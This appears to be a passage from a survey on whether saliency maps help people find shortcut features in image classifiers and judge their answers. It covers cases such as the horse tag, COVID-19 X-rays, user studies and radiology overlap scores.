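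## Can a map expose a classifier that relies on the wrong feature?

A saliency map can't show why a network learned to use a watermark, but a map that highlights the watermark can alert a developer that something is wrong. Developers often use maps to look for such spurious features, or shortcuts, which appear with a class in the training data but have no real connection with it. The test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same shortcut, so a classifier can rely on it and still score well until someone uses the classifier on images from another source. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

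### The horse tag, the husky and the COVID-19 X-rays

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on the PASCAL VOC photographs: a neural network and a model that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses very accurately, and nobody suspected a fault. But when maps were made with LRP, the network's map marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map marked a tag in the lower left corner that named the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the tags in the collection of 9,963 images.

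The researchers then cut the tag out of some pictures, which considerably weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" score and left the network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". This is probably the best evidence that maps can help find faults, because the map pointed to a problem nobody had suspected and distinguished two models that looked equally good on the test images.

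In the husky experiment, by contrast, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built in the fault. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had some training in machine learning. The classifier had got two of the ten wrong, labelling a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. After the students saw the same ten pictures with LIME explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

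The experiment's design made the flaw easier to spot than it would be in a real audit. The two errors already suggested that the classifier relied on snow, and nearly half the students had thought of this without LIME. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without LIME's explanations.

When DeGrave, Janizek and Lee wrote *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), they knew that several published detectors had been trained on X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. A network could use any difference between the sources to tell the two groups apart. They trained similar networks on 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on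 X-rays from Spain, which was good evidence of a fault before anyone looked at a saliency map.

The maps helped to identify the shortcuts. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, arrows, and the letters that label the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and his co-authors then swapped these letters between positive and negative X-rays. This changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, probably because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

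A Grad-CAM map in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* marked the letter "R" on the X-ray of a COVID-19 patient. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM consistently marked medically relevant areas such as the lower lungs. Finer gradient maps of the same network also marked monitor wires, tubes and annotations, so the choice of method can affect which shortcuts an auditor notices.

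### Planting a fault on purpose

We can't tell from these cases how often maps fail to expose a shortcut, because shortcuts that nobody found don't get reported. To measure that, researchers need classifiers with a known fault.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animals in them, so it had learned to use the background. Most of the 15 attribution methods they tested put importance on the background. The researchers compared each method's maps with an ideal map that marked only the background. On the SSIM scale, where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second standard, but that standard was more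 lenient because it incorporated each method's own map of the background alone.

People who see the maps do not always reject a classifier that relies on the wrong feature. In the same study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. With input gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on a spurious feature. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants said that the faulty model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because its predictions looked wrong.

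Unlike the researchers in that experiment, an auditor may not know which feature to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and in each collection they gave one class a spurious feature (a small text tag, stripes or a blurred background). They counted a model as faulty if adding this feature to images from other classes made it predict that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every feature and class.

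These are the SSIM scores for hand X-rays with the tag:

| Maps compared | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged X-rays, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on tagged X-rays, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty model against sound model, on X-rays without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

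The first row is encouraging for someone who already suspects that the classifier relies on the tag. They can choose an X-ray with the tag, make a map for the class associated with it, and check whether the map marks the tag.

But the second row shows that a map may also mark the tag when the model doesn't rely on it. On the dog photographs, the input gradient's maps were slightly closer to the ideal for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). Colour on a tag therefore isn't enough to show that a classifier relies on it. Clark and colleagues similarly found that maps marked a watermark whether or not it had been a clue in training. The horse and COVID-19 cases are convincing because the researchers also edited the images.

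The third row is about an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at X-rays without it. Adebayo and his co-authors conclude that the maps give no useful warning here. Their scores support this conclusion less clearly than they claim, since by their own rule of thumb a score between 0.2 and 0.4 means that two maps are only weakly similar. By that rule, the faulty model's maps did look different from the sound model's for three of the four methods. But an auditor normally has no sound model to compare with, and no map can mark a tag that isn't in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of measuring whether explanations reveal unknown spurious features, and reaches a more favorable conclusion about some explanations.

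The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag or the stripes, and all four methods performed poorly on it even when the researchers knew it was there. A tag has its own place in the image, so a map that highlights that place nearly identifies the feature, but a highlighted background could mean that the classifier relies on the blur, the brightness or the grass.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate dog classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. Only some were warned about possible spurious features. With or without the warning, people who saw only the faulty model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4, and people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a 3, although the paper marks this result as statistically significant only for those who had no warning. The maps seem to have made people more doubtful, but not enough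 to reject the model. The only median below the midpoint was a 2, from people who had been warned and who used TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has chosen in advance.

### How practitioners search for faults

In practice, developers have other tools besides maps. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) asked 18 machine learning practitioners to take over a bird classifier from a fictional intern and decide whether it was ready for use. Each had an hour with an interface that combined SmoothGrad maps, features that crowd workers had named from such maps, accuracy for pairs of species, and notes on what an expert would look for.

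The classifier had several planted faults. All the gila woodpeckers in the training photographs appeared with a cactus, but some in the test photographs did not, so relying on the cactus led to visible errors. The classifier also recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them. The test photographs had the water too, so the classifier still gave correct answers and the fault went unnoticed.

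The participants found an average of 3.5 faults and ways to correct them, and the most successful found seven. But they concentrated on species with many errors and didn't think to look for faults behind correct answers unless the researchers prompted them. Some found such faults by accident while investigating an error, because the interface also showed maps for correctly classified birds and they noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong place.

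Some participants also misread the maps. They assumed that any feature the classifier used in correctly classified images was a proper one, and so blamed the features it used in misclassified images. One decided after a few images that the classifier relied too much on colour, then looked for more images that supported this and stopped searching for other faults. Every participant had the full set of tools, so we can't tell from the study how much the maps alone contributed.

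### When the map is on the bird

The monk parakeet was the only green bird in the training photographs, and the classifier learned to recognise it by colour alone. A faithful map of a parakeet would mark the bird, which would reassure most people even though the classifier was using only the bird's colour and could mistake other green birds for monk parakeets. One experienced participant in the study by Balayn and colleagues noticed cases in which the map covered the bird but the classifier seemed to be using the wrong features, or too few. The participant was alerted by the classifier's wrong answer, and the map would have given no sign of the problem if the answer had been right.

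People who check a classifier with saliency maps usually infer what it relies on from where the map highlights. If the map highlights the bird, they conclude that the classifier recognises the bird. This reasoning works much better for raising suspicion than for removing it. Nothing about a hospital's tag is relevant to a disease, so a classifier that relies on any property of the tag has a problem. But a bird has dozens of properties, some of which may be spurious, so highlighting on the bird doesn't show that the classifier relies on a relevant one.

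The risk is more serious in medicine. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mention networks that detected cancer from staining patterns specific to a laboratory or scanner. The stain covers both the tumour and the tissue around it, so a map could outline the tumour perfectly while the network responded only to the stain. Some shortcuts may be invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can tell a person's sex and race from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't identify the features that make this possible.

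A map can also look right because the image doesn't contain the shortcut. As Delzer and Bender point out, a classifier may use proper features on most images and the spurious one only where it appears. If a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, someone who looked at maps of five randomly chosen horses would see no tag about a third of the time. If only 1% had a tag, someone who looked at a hundred maps would still see no tag 37% of the time.

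### Checks that don't need a map

A simple alternative to a map is to compare a classifier's accuracy across subgroups, which can reveal that something is wrong. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, trained a classifier to detect fluid around the lungs using X-rays in which 90% of the patients with fluid were women and 90% of those without it were men. They tested it on equal numbers from all four combinations of sex and diagnosis. For one type of network, accuracy was 41 percentage points higher in the best group than in the worst. The gap was 12 points when they trained the same type of network on balanced data.

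This check requires a label for the suspected feature, and nobody had recorded which horse pictures had a tag. It also requires enough images of the rare combinations, such as men with fluid around the lungs, and real data may contain few of them. The gap shows that the classifier does worse on some people, but not what it responds to in the image.

Testing a classifier at another hospital doesn't require anyone to guess the shortcut, and it was how DeGrave and colleagues first noticed the fault in their COVID-19 networks. But they warn that some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. Their networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections of images. If either is correlated with the diagnosis in both collections, a classifier that relies on it will still appear to work.

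Edited images give the most direct evidence of whether a classifier relies on the wrong feature. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes how Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some COVID-19 classifiers performed no worse. This is strong evidence of a fault, and finding it didn't require a map. Recolouring the parakeet without changing its shape would test the effect of colour separately, but the auditor still needs a hunch or a map to decide what to edit.

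### Sorting thousands of maps

Looking at maps one by one is slow and may miss rare shortcuts, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a way to group them, called spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy. It makes a map $h_i$ for every image in a class, usually at reduced size, and calculates how similar each pair of maps is. Delzer and Bender give a common formula for the similarity:

$$s_{ij}=e^{-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

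Here $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls as the maps become more different. A clustering algorithm then groups maps that resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. A person inspects a few maps from each group and decides what they have in common.

For the Fisher vector model, SpRAy separated the horse pictures into four groups. One showed a horse and rider, one showed hurdles and other riding equipment, and two showed the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network that had seemed sound compared with the Fisher vector model. Some aeroplane maps highlighted the borders of the image, where the software had added padding to make the picture square. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye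 without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which supports the finding independently of the maps.

This is evidence that maps can expose an unknown shortcut if someone examines enough of them together. However, when Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on data with very few examples of the rare combinations, it struggled with these and with complex features. Maps are easy to group when the shortcut always appears in the same corner, but not when it moves around with the object or covers the whole image.

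Achara and colleagues use two extra networks to decide which parts of a map are suspicious. One learns the same task from balanced data, and the other learns to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex. For each image, the method divides the three networks' maps into regions and ranks the regions by importance. Let $u$ be the ranking for the network under audit, $v$ the ranking for the network that predicts the attribute, and $w$ the ranking for the balanced network. The method measures how much $u$ and $v$ still agree after removing whatever a linear formula can predict from $w$:

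$$\rho=\mathrm{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\,r_{v|w}\big)$$

The two $r$ terms are what remains of $u$ and $v$. A high $\rho$ suggests that the audited network focuses on regions used to identify the patient's sex, beyond what the task itself explains. The method then groups images with similar patterns. In the X-ray experiment, the suspicious regions were mostly around the breast shadow and below the lungs, which is consistent with a network using sex as a shortcut. The groups also helped find errors. The researchers estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to choose the riskiest 20% of the other half. Those images contained far more than 20% of the errors in that half.

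Covering the suspicious regions gave less consistent results. If the network relies on these regions, covering them should narrow the accuracy gap between subgroups. It did for the X-rays, but the gap widened for birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The researchers covered only an eighth of each image, so most of the background was still visible, and they acknowledge that the covered patches may themselves disturb the network. The method also can locate a shortcut only if the auditor already suspects the attribute involved and has labels for it.

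*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) looks for the shortcut in the training images instead. In one test, the researchers added a small patch to dog pictures in the training data, which led the network to mistake ships with the patch for dogs. For each mistaken ship, their method finds the training image that contributed most to the error and maps the pixels responsible. As the share of training pictures with the patch grew, more of the highest-ranked pixels fell inside it. This brings a developer closer to the source of the fault than an ordinary map does, but the test began with ships that already had the patch.

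## Do maps help people predict a classifier's answers and catch its errors?

Most people who use a classifier want to know what it will do with the next image and whether to believe its current answer. Researchers have run many experiments on whether saliency maps help with this, and the results are not very encouraging. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of 68 user studies, found some benefits, but the maps more often made no difference, and it was not unusual for them to make people's performance worse.

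### What the experiments measure

In a forward prediction test, participants study some images and the classifier's answers, then guess its answers on new images. A guess is correct if it matches the classifier's answer, even when that answer is wrong. For example, someone who has worked out that a classifier relies on snow to identify wolves should guess "wolf" for a husky on snow. Some participants see maps while they study and others don't, so the difference between the groups' scores measures how much the maps helped.

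Error detection tests more directly whether people know when to believe the classifier. Participants see an image, the classifier's answer and a map, then say whether the answer is correct. Someone who recognises what is in the image can do this well without using the map or understanding the classifier. Other experiments ask people to estimate how often the classifier is right about a class.

Many studies only ask people for ratings. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision how strongly they agreed that a map gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added text from a language model to several types of explanation, including saliency maps. The text raised people's ratings of their understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26 points on a five-point scale.

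Ratings like these can rise even when people's predictions don't improve, because the questions don't test whether people's beliefs about the classifier are correct. A map that covers the bird looks like a good reason for the answer whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can raise trust in both. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked participants to rate their own understanding of an explanation method at three points. The average rating was 3.7 before a task, 3.8 after it, and 3.5 once participants knew their results. Several participants said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

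Some recent experiments have objective answers but don't test whether maps help people predict a classifier's answers. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people tried to name an object from a heat map and a partly hidden version of the photograph, which tests whether people can recognise the marked region. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at maps of photographs with at least two objects and said which one the model was focusing on. A map could do well on either test without helping people predict the model's mistakes.

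### Guessing the next answer

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues showed 64 people with technical backgrounds 14 photographs and asked whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each. Each photograph came with 12 similar training images and the network's answers to them. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these images, missed it in three, and detected an animal that wasn't there in three. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of the 12 examples, but nobody saw a map of the photograph they were asked about.

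The people with maps guessed correctly 60.7% of the time, and those without them 55.1%. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct guess per 14 photographs. Both groups would have done better by answering "yes" every time, which would have scored 71% because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs.

The maps did change what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network responded to, 84% of the features named by people with maps were things that a map can mark, such as ears, legs or an outline, compared with 55% for people without maps. People without maps were more likely to mention the background or the colour of the horse photographs. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that maps may draw attention away from lighting and contrast, which can also affect a network's answer,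 because they don't belong to any one place.

Participants in both groups expected the network to be correct 67% of the time, but it was correct on only 43% of the photographs. They predicted fewer than half of its errors. The maps for animals that the network missed were little help because they were nearly blank. If a network detects hardly any evidence of a cat, a map of the evidence for "cat" will be almost empty and won't show what was missing.

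Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 participants recruited online. Each person had three rounds of training with five images, and after each round guessed the classifier's answers on seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps during the test was important because a map that merely revealed the answer would otherwise get a perfect score without teaching participants anything.

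One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps from a program that marks whatever stands out in a picture and has no access to the classifier. This second group controlled for the possibility that any map would help simply by making people pay more attention.

The researchers define the usefulness of a method after $K$ training images as a ratio:

$$\text{Utility}_K=\frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\big)}$$

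Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer to a new image $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the guess of a person who trained with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the guess of a person who trained on the same images without them. A value above 1 means the maps helped.

There were three tasks, with about 240 people in each. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, a classifier separated two families of leaves that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, half of which the classifier got wrong. These are the percentages of correct guesses, averaged over the three rounds:

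| What people saw during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map made without the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Input gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Input gradient multiplied by the image | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
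| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

The husky column shows the strongest result in favor of maps in any of these experiments. Grad-CAM raised the score by 21 points, a utility of 1.34, and occlusion and SmoothGrad also did significantly better than no map. This result supports the earlier husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, which lacked a no-map comparison group. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly on the leaves, but no method helped significantly on the foxes.

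### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special training whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Half worked with ImageNet's many classes and half with breeds of dog. Everyone saw the network's label, its confidence, a short definition of the class and three random training images of it. One group saw nothing more. Each of the other groups also saw either a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbation map (which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high), a map of the most conspicuous object made without the classifier, or the three training images of the predicted class whose representations in the network were most similar to the photograph's.

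A third of the photographs were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had altered them very slightly to make the network fail. These are the percentages of correct judgments on all the photographs:

| Added to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
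| Three nearest training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the nearest images helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM did, and the three kinds of map did not differ significantly from one another. The advantage of the nearest images makes sense in cases like a bee-eater that the network mislabels as a lorikeet. The three nearest images show lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacks, so a person can see the mistake, whereas a heat map usually marks the bird whether the label is right or wrong. But on the dog images, people did significantly worse with either the nearest images or extremal perturbation than with nothing extra.

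The maps look better if one leaves out the adversarial photographs and weights the rest by how often each type occurs in practice. A program that accepted the network's ImageNet labels above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the label and the confidence reached 84.8%, and heat maps raised this to as much as 88.8%. However, the map made without the classifier gave a similar benefit. People couldn't have learned from it how the network had reached its answer, but perhaps it helped them find the object and check the label themselves.

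Excluding the adversarial photographs also changed the dog results, but not in favor of heat maps. The program was right 81.1% of the time. People with heat maps did worse than that, while people with the nearest images did slightly better, at 82.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues found that maps and nearest images each made people more likely to accept a network's answers. The HIVE experiments are better known for this problem, but they are weaker evidence that the maps cause it. Participants saw a photograph and a map without class names and said whether they thought the network's prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so the maps clearly did little to help them spot errors. But nobody judged the same predictions without a map (with no class names either, they would have had nothing to base a judgment on),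 so we can't tell how much of their belief came from the maps and how much from a general willingness to trust the network.

Kim and colleagues therefore relied mainly on another task, in which people saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same bird, each for a different species, and chose the one for the correct species. People chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network's prediction was correct, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the network was wrong, they could still identify the species it had predicted 53.6% of the time. The maps thus helped people identify the network's answer, but gave them almost no help in judging whether it was correct.

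*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE relies on people's finely graded ratings of vague concepts, and that such ratings are unreliable. The objection mainly concerns HIVE's tests of prototype explanations and applies less to the choice among four maps.

### Judging how often the classifier is right

A developer deciding whether to release a classifier may care more about its accuracy on a whole class than about any single answer. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested how well 166 graduates in information technology could judge this accuracy with the help of maps. Each saw maps from only one method: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with maps, estimated the network's accuracy on the class, and said which of six more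 photographs it would classify correctly.

Grad-CAM was the best of the three for this purpose. Its users' estimates were off by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with 20 for guided backpropagation and 21 for LIME. They were also wrong about fewer individual photographs than LIME's users, but still got 37% wrong. Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly, so those ratings alone would not have revealed Grad-CAM's advantage.

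The experiment gives developers a reason to prefer Grad-CAM over LIME. It had no group without maps, so it doesn't show whether people do better with Grad-CAM than with the three photographs alone.

### When maps help

Colin and colleagues think that maps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. When a map marks the background behind a wolf, people can guess that the rule is about snow, but a marked ear on a fox doesn't suggest a particular rule. To test this, the researchers compared the marked regions of the two classes using a standard measure of how alike two image patches look to people. The maps helped less when the regions were more alike.

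This explanation fits the earlier complaint that maps were "just highlighting the bird". It would also explain why maps often expose a classifier that relies on a hospital's tag but not one that recognises parakeets by colour. But it rests on three tasks, which also differed in other ways. The leaf task shows that maps can help even when a task is hard. Once a map pointed people to a leaf's veins or edge, they may have seen the difference between the families for themselves.

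The type of image also affects which method is easiest to read. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) hid everything in a photograph except the regions that a map ranked highest and asked people what the photograph showed. Grad-CAM's regions worked well for indoor scenes and landscapes but poorly for single objects. The reverse was true of XRAI, which scores connected regions instead of separate pixels.

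People's own knowledge matters too, particularly for catching errors. Most people know what a cauldron looks like and can check the label on a photograph of one, but they can't check the label on a Gordon setter unless they know the breed, which they can't learn from a patch of red on the dog's head. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments on text and found a similar pattern. Explanations helped people spot deceptive writing because they supplied information that people lacked, but helped little in judging whether a text was positive or negative because they added almost nothing to what people already knew.

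Studies disagree partly because they compare the maps with different things, and guessing is a weak standard. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people to choose the more accurate of two models that predicted rental prices, and gave some of them importance scores that were random numbers. In one version of the task, people with random scores chose correctly 60% of the time. If the researchers had compared this only with the 50% expected from guessing, they might have concluded that random numbers were a useful explanation. The models used tables of data, but the same mistake is possible with images, where the nearest equivalent of the random numbers is the map made without the classifier.

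### Do faithfulness scores predict usefulness?

Most researchers who invent an attribution method test it with automatic scores and never with users, though there is little evidence that the scores predict how much the maps help people.

Colin and colleagues found no clear relation between a method's usefulness and its score on a deletion test. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful on the huskies and the leaves. Kares and colleagues similarly found that guided backpropagation did best on four of seven automatic measures, including deletion, but people using Grad-CAM made the best estimates.

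Kares and colleagues also checked whether people estimated accuracy better on the classes whose maps had better scores. With seven measures and three methods, 12 of the 21 possible relations were statistically significant. Better scores went with better estimates in five of these and with worse estimates in the other seven. Deletion was one of the more promising measures, since it had a relation in the expected direction for guided backpropagation and LIME. However, every participant saw the same 12 classes, and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between classes. A few unusually easy or hard classes could have produced some of these relations.

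Localisation scores, which measure how well a map overlaps with the object, are no better at predicting people's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found a weak positive correlation for Grad-CAM on ImageNet (between 0.15 and 0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and essentially none in the other cases. Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relation in HIVE. Localisation doesn't measure faithfulness, though, because if a classifier identifies wolves by the snow around them, a faithful map would highlight the snow and miss the wolf.

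These results don't prove that faithfulness is unimportant to users, because the methods also differed in how their maps looked, and a faithful map that is hard to read may help people less than a cruder one. To separate the two effects, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the appearance of the heat maps the same in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* and changed only how much of the marking fell on the right place. They used made-up line graphs instead of images so that the 200 participants couldn't rely on what they knew about the objects. A simulated classifier put each graph into one of two classes, and the marking overlapped with the deciding part of the graph by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

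People predicted the classifier's answers less well when the maps were 70% correct than when they were 100% correct. Lowering correctness to 55% made no further difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A map's accuracy therefore seems to matter to people, although a small improvement in a faithfulness score may not. Even with perfect maps, only some participants predicted much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the maps were fully correct, so a user with a faulty map could not have told from a feeling of understanding that something was wrong.

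### Would trained users do better?

Defenders of saliency maps can reasonably object that these experiments put the maps at a disadvantage. Colin's participants had 15 training images and finished in five to eight minutes. Grad-CAM sessions in HIVE averaged about seven minutes, and the typical participant had heard of machine learning but didn't quite know the basics. A developer, by contrast, may spend weeks with one classifier, look at hundreds of its maps, and learn which patterns tend to indicate a problem. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores how much users know about machine learning, and that novices and experts may need different explanations. Kim and colleagues say that an ideal test would involve experts in the subject or users of a real application.

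People also need to find out when they have misread a map, but many experiments don't give them that feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) draws on ten studies in which people working with AI received feedback on their performance during the main task. Several of those studies used no explanations, so they provide little evidence about whether practice makes saliency maps more useful.

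The little direct evidence on experts doesn't show a large benefit. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time, slightly less often than untrained users of Grad-CAM, and the six who used the nearest training images were right 77% of the time. With so few people, the difference from untrained users could easily be due to chance. The test also had no group of experts working without explanations, so it can't show whether Grad-CAM helped them. And the participants were experts in machine learning, not in the things in the photographs. A dog breeder or an ornithologist might notice that a map had missed the one marking that separates two breeds or species, as one participant in the Merlin interviews did with the marsh wren's eyebrow.

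## Do maps help doctors read medical images?

Doctors have the subject knowledge that most participants in the experiments on birds and dogs lacked. A radiologist who sees a red patch over a lung can examine that part of the image and judge whether the tissue looks diseased. Radiologists should therefore be among the people most likely to catch a classifier's errors with the help of maps.

The claim that a map marks the disease and the claim that seeing the map improves the doctor's decision need separate tests, because either can be true without the other. A map may outline a large tumour perfectly without improving the doctor's decision, because she had already seen the tumour. A blurred patch that overlaps badly with a small nodule may still make her look again in the right place.

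### Does the map mark the disease?

In 2022, researchers published a comparison of seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, in a test set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, which gave the researchers a human score to compare with the maps' scores.

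They used two measures. The first is intersection over union, which compares the region $A$ that the map marks with the region $B$ inside the expert's outline:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The score is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. A map that covers a whole nodule but marks an area four times as large scores 0.25. The second measure, the hit rate, is less strict and is how often the highest point of the map falls inside the outline.

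Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but it did worse than the second group of radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap score was 24% lower than theirs and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its overlap score was 76% lower and its hit rate was 66% lower. Grad-CAM had a higher overlap score than the radiologists on two findings. On one of them, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), its score was more than double theirs. Its hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs on any finding.

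The radiologists often disagreed about borders too. Their highest average overlap with the first group's outlines was 0.72, for an enlarged heart, so it isn't reasonable to expect a map to score close to 1.

The maps did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular in shape. For example, the network was very good at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, it scored the one with the device higher about 97% of the time. Yet the average overlap was only 0.16, and the map's highest point fell on a device only 36% of the time. The researchers suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is part of the reason. On X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide, each of its 14 × 14 cells covers a block more than 140 pixels across, which is too large to trace a thin tube.

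The maps overlapped better with the outlines when the network was more confident, but across all ten findings the correlation was weak (0.29).

Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. They trained a network to distinguish CT images of patients with and without lung cancer. On 912 images, the Grad-CAM maps had an average overlap of 0.72 with tumours that radiologists had outlined, and the highest point fell on the tumour 91% of the time. The maps missed or barely marked three to five lesions, mostly faint ones or ones under 3 mm across. The task may be easier than with X-rays, because CT images show a thin slice of the body without ribs and heart lying over the lungs. But it is surprising that the maps matched the outlines so closely, because the network worked on images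 of only 128 × 128 pixels. If a slice is 35 cm wide, each pixel covers nearly 3 mm.

### What poor overlap means

A poor overlap score can come from a bad map or, as with the wolf and the snow, from a faithful map of a network that relies on another part of the image. For example, a network might recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors inserted to treat it, and the low score would then be a useful warning. But if the map is wrong, a hospital might reject a sound classifier because of it. The researchers who compared the seven methods say that their scores can't distinguish these cases, and they advise against using maps to judge whether a network relies on the right part of the image.

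A good score is also less reassuring than it seems, because the heart is in roughly the same position on most frontal chest X-rays. A fixed patch in the middle of the picture, drawn without a classifier, would overlap fairly well with an enlarged heart.

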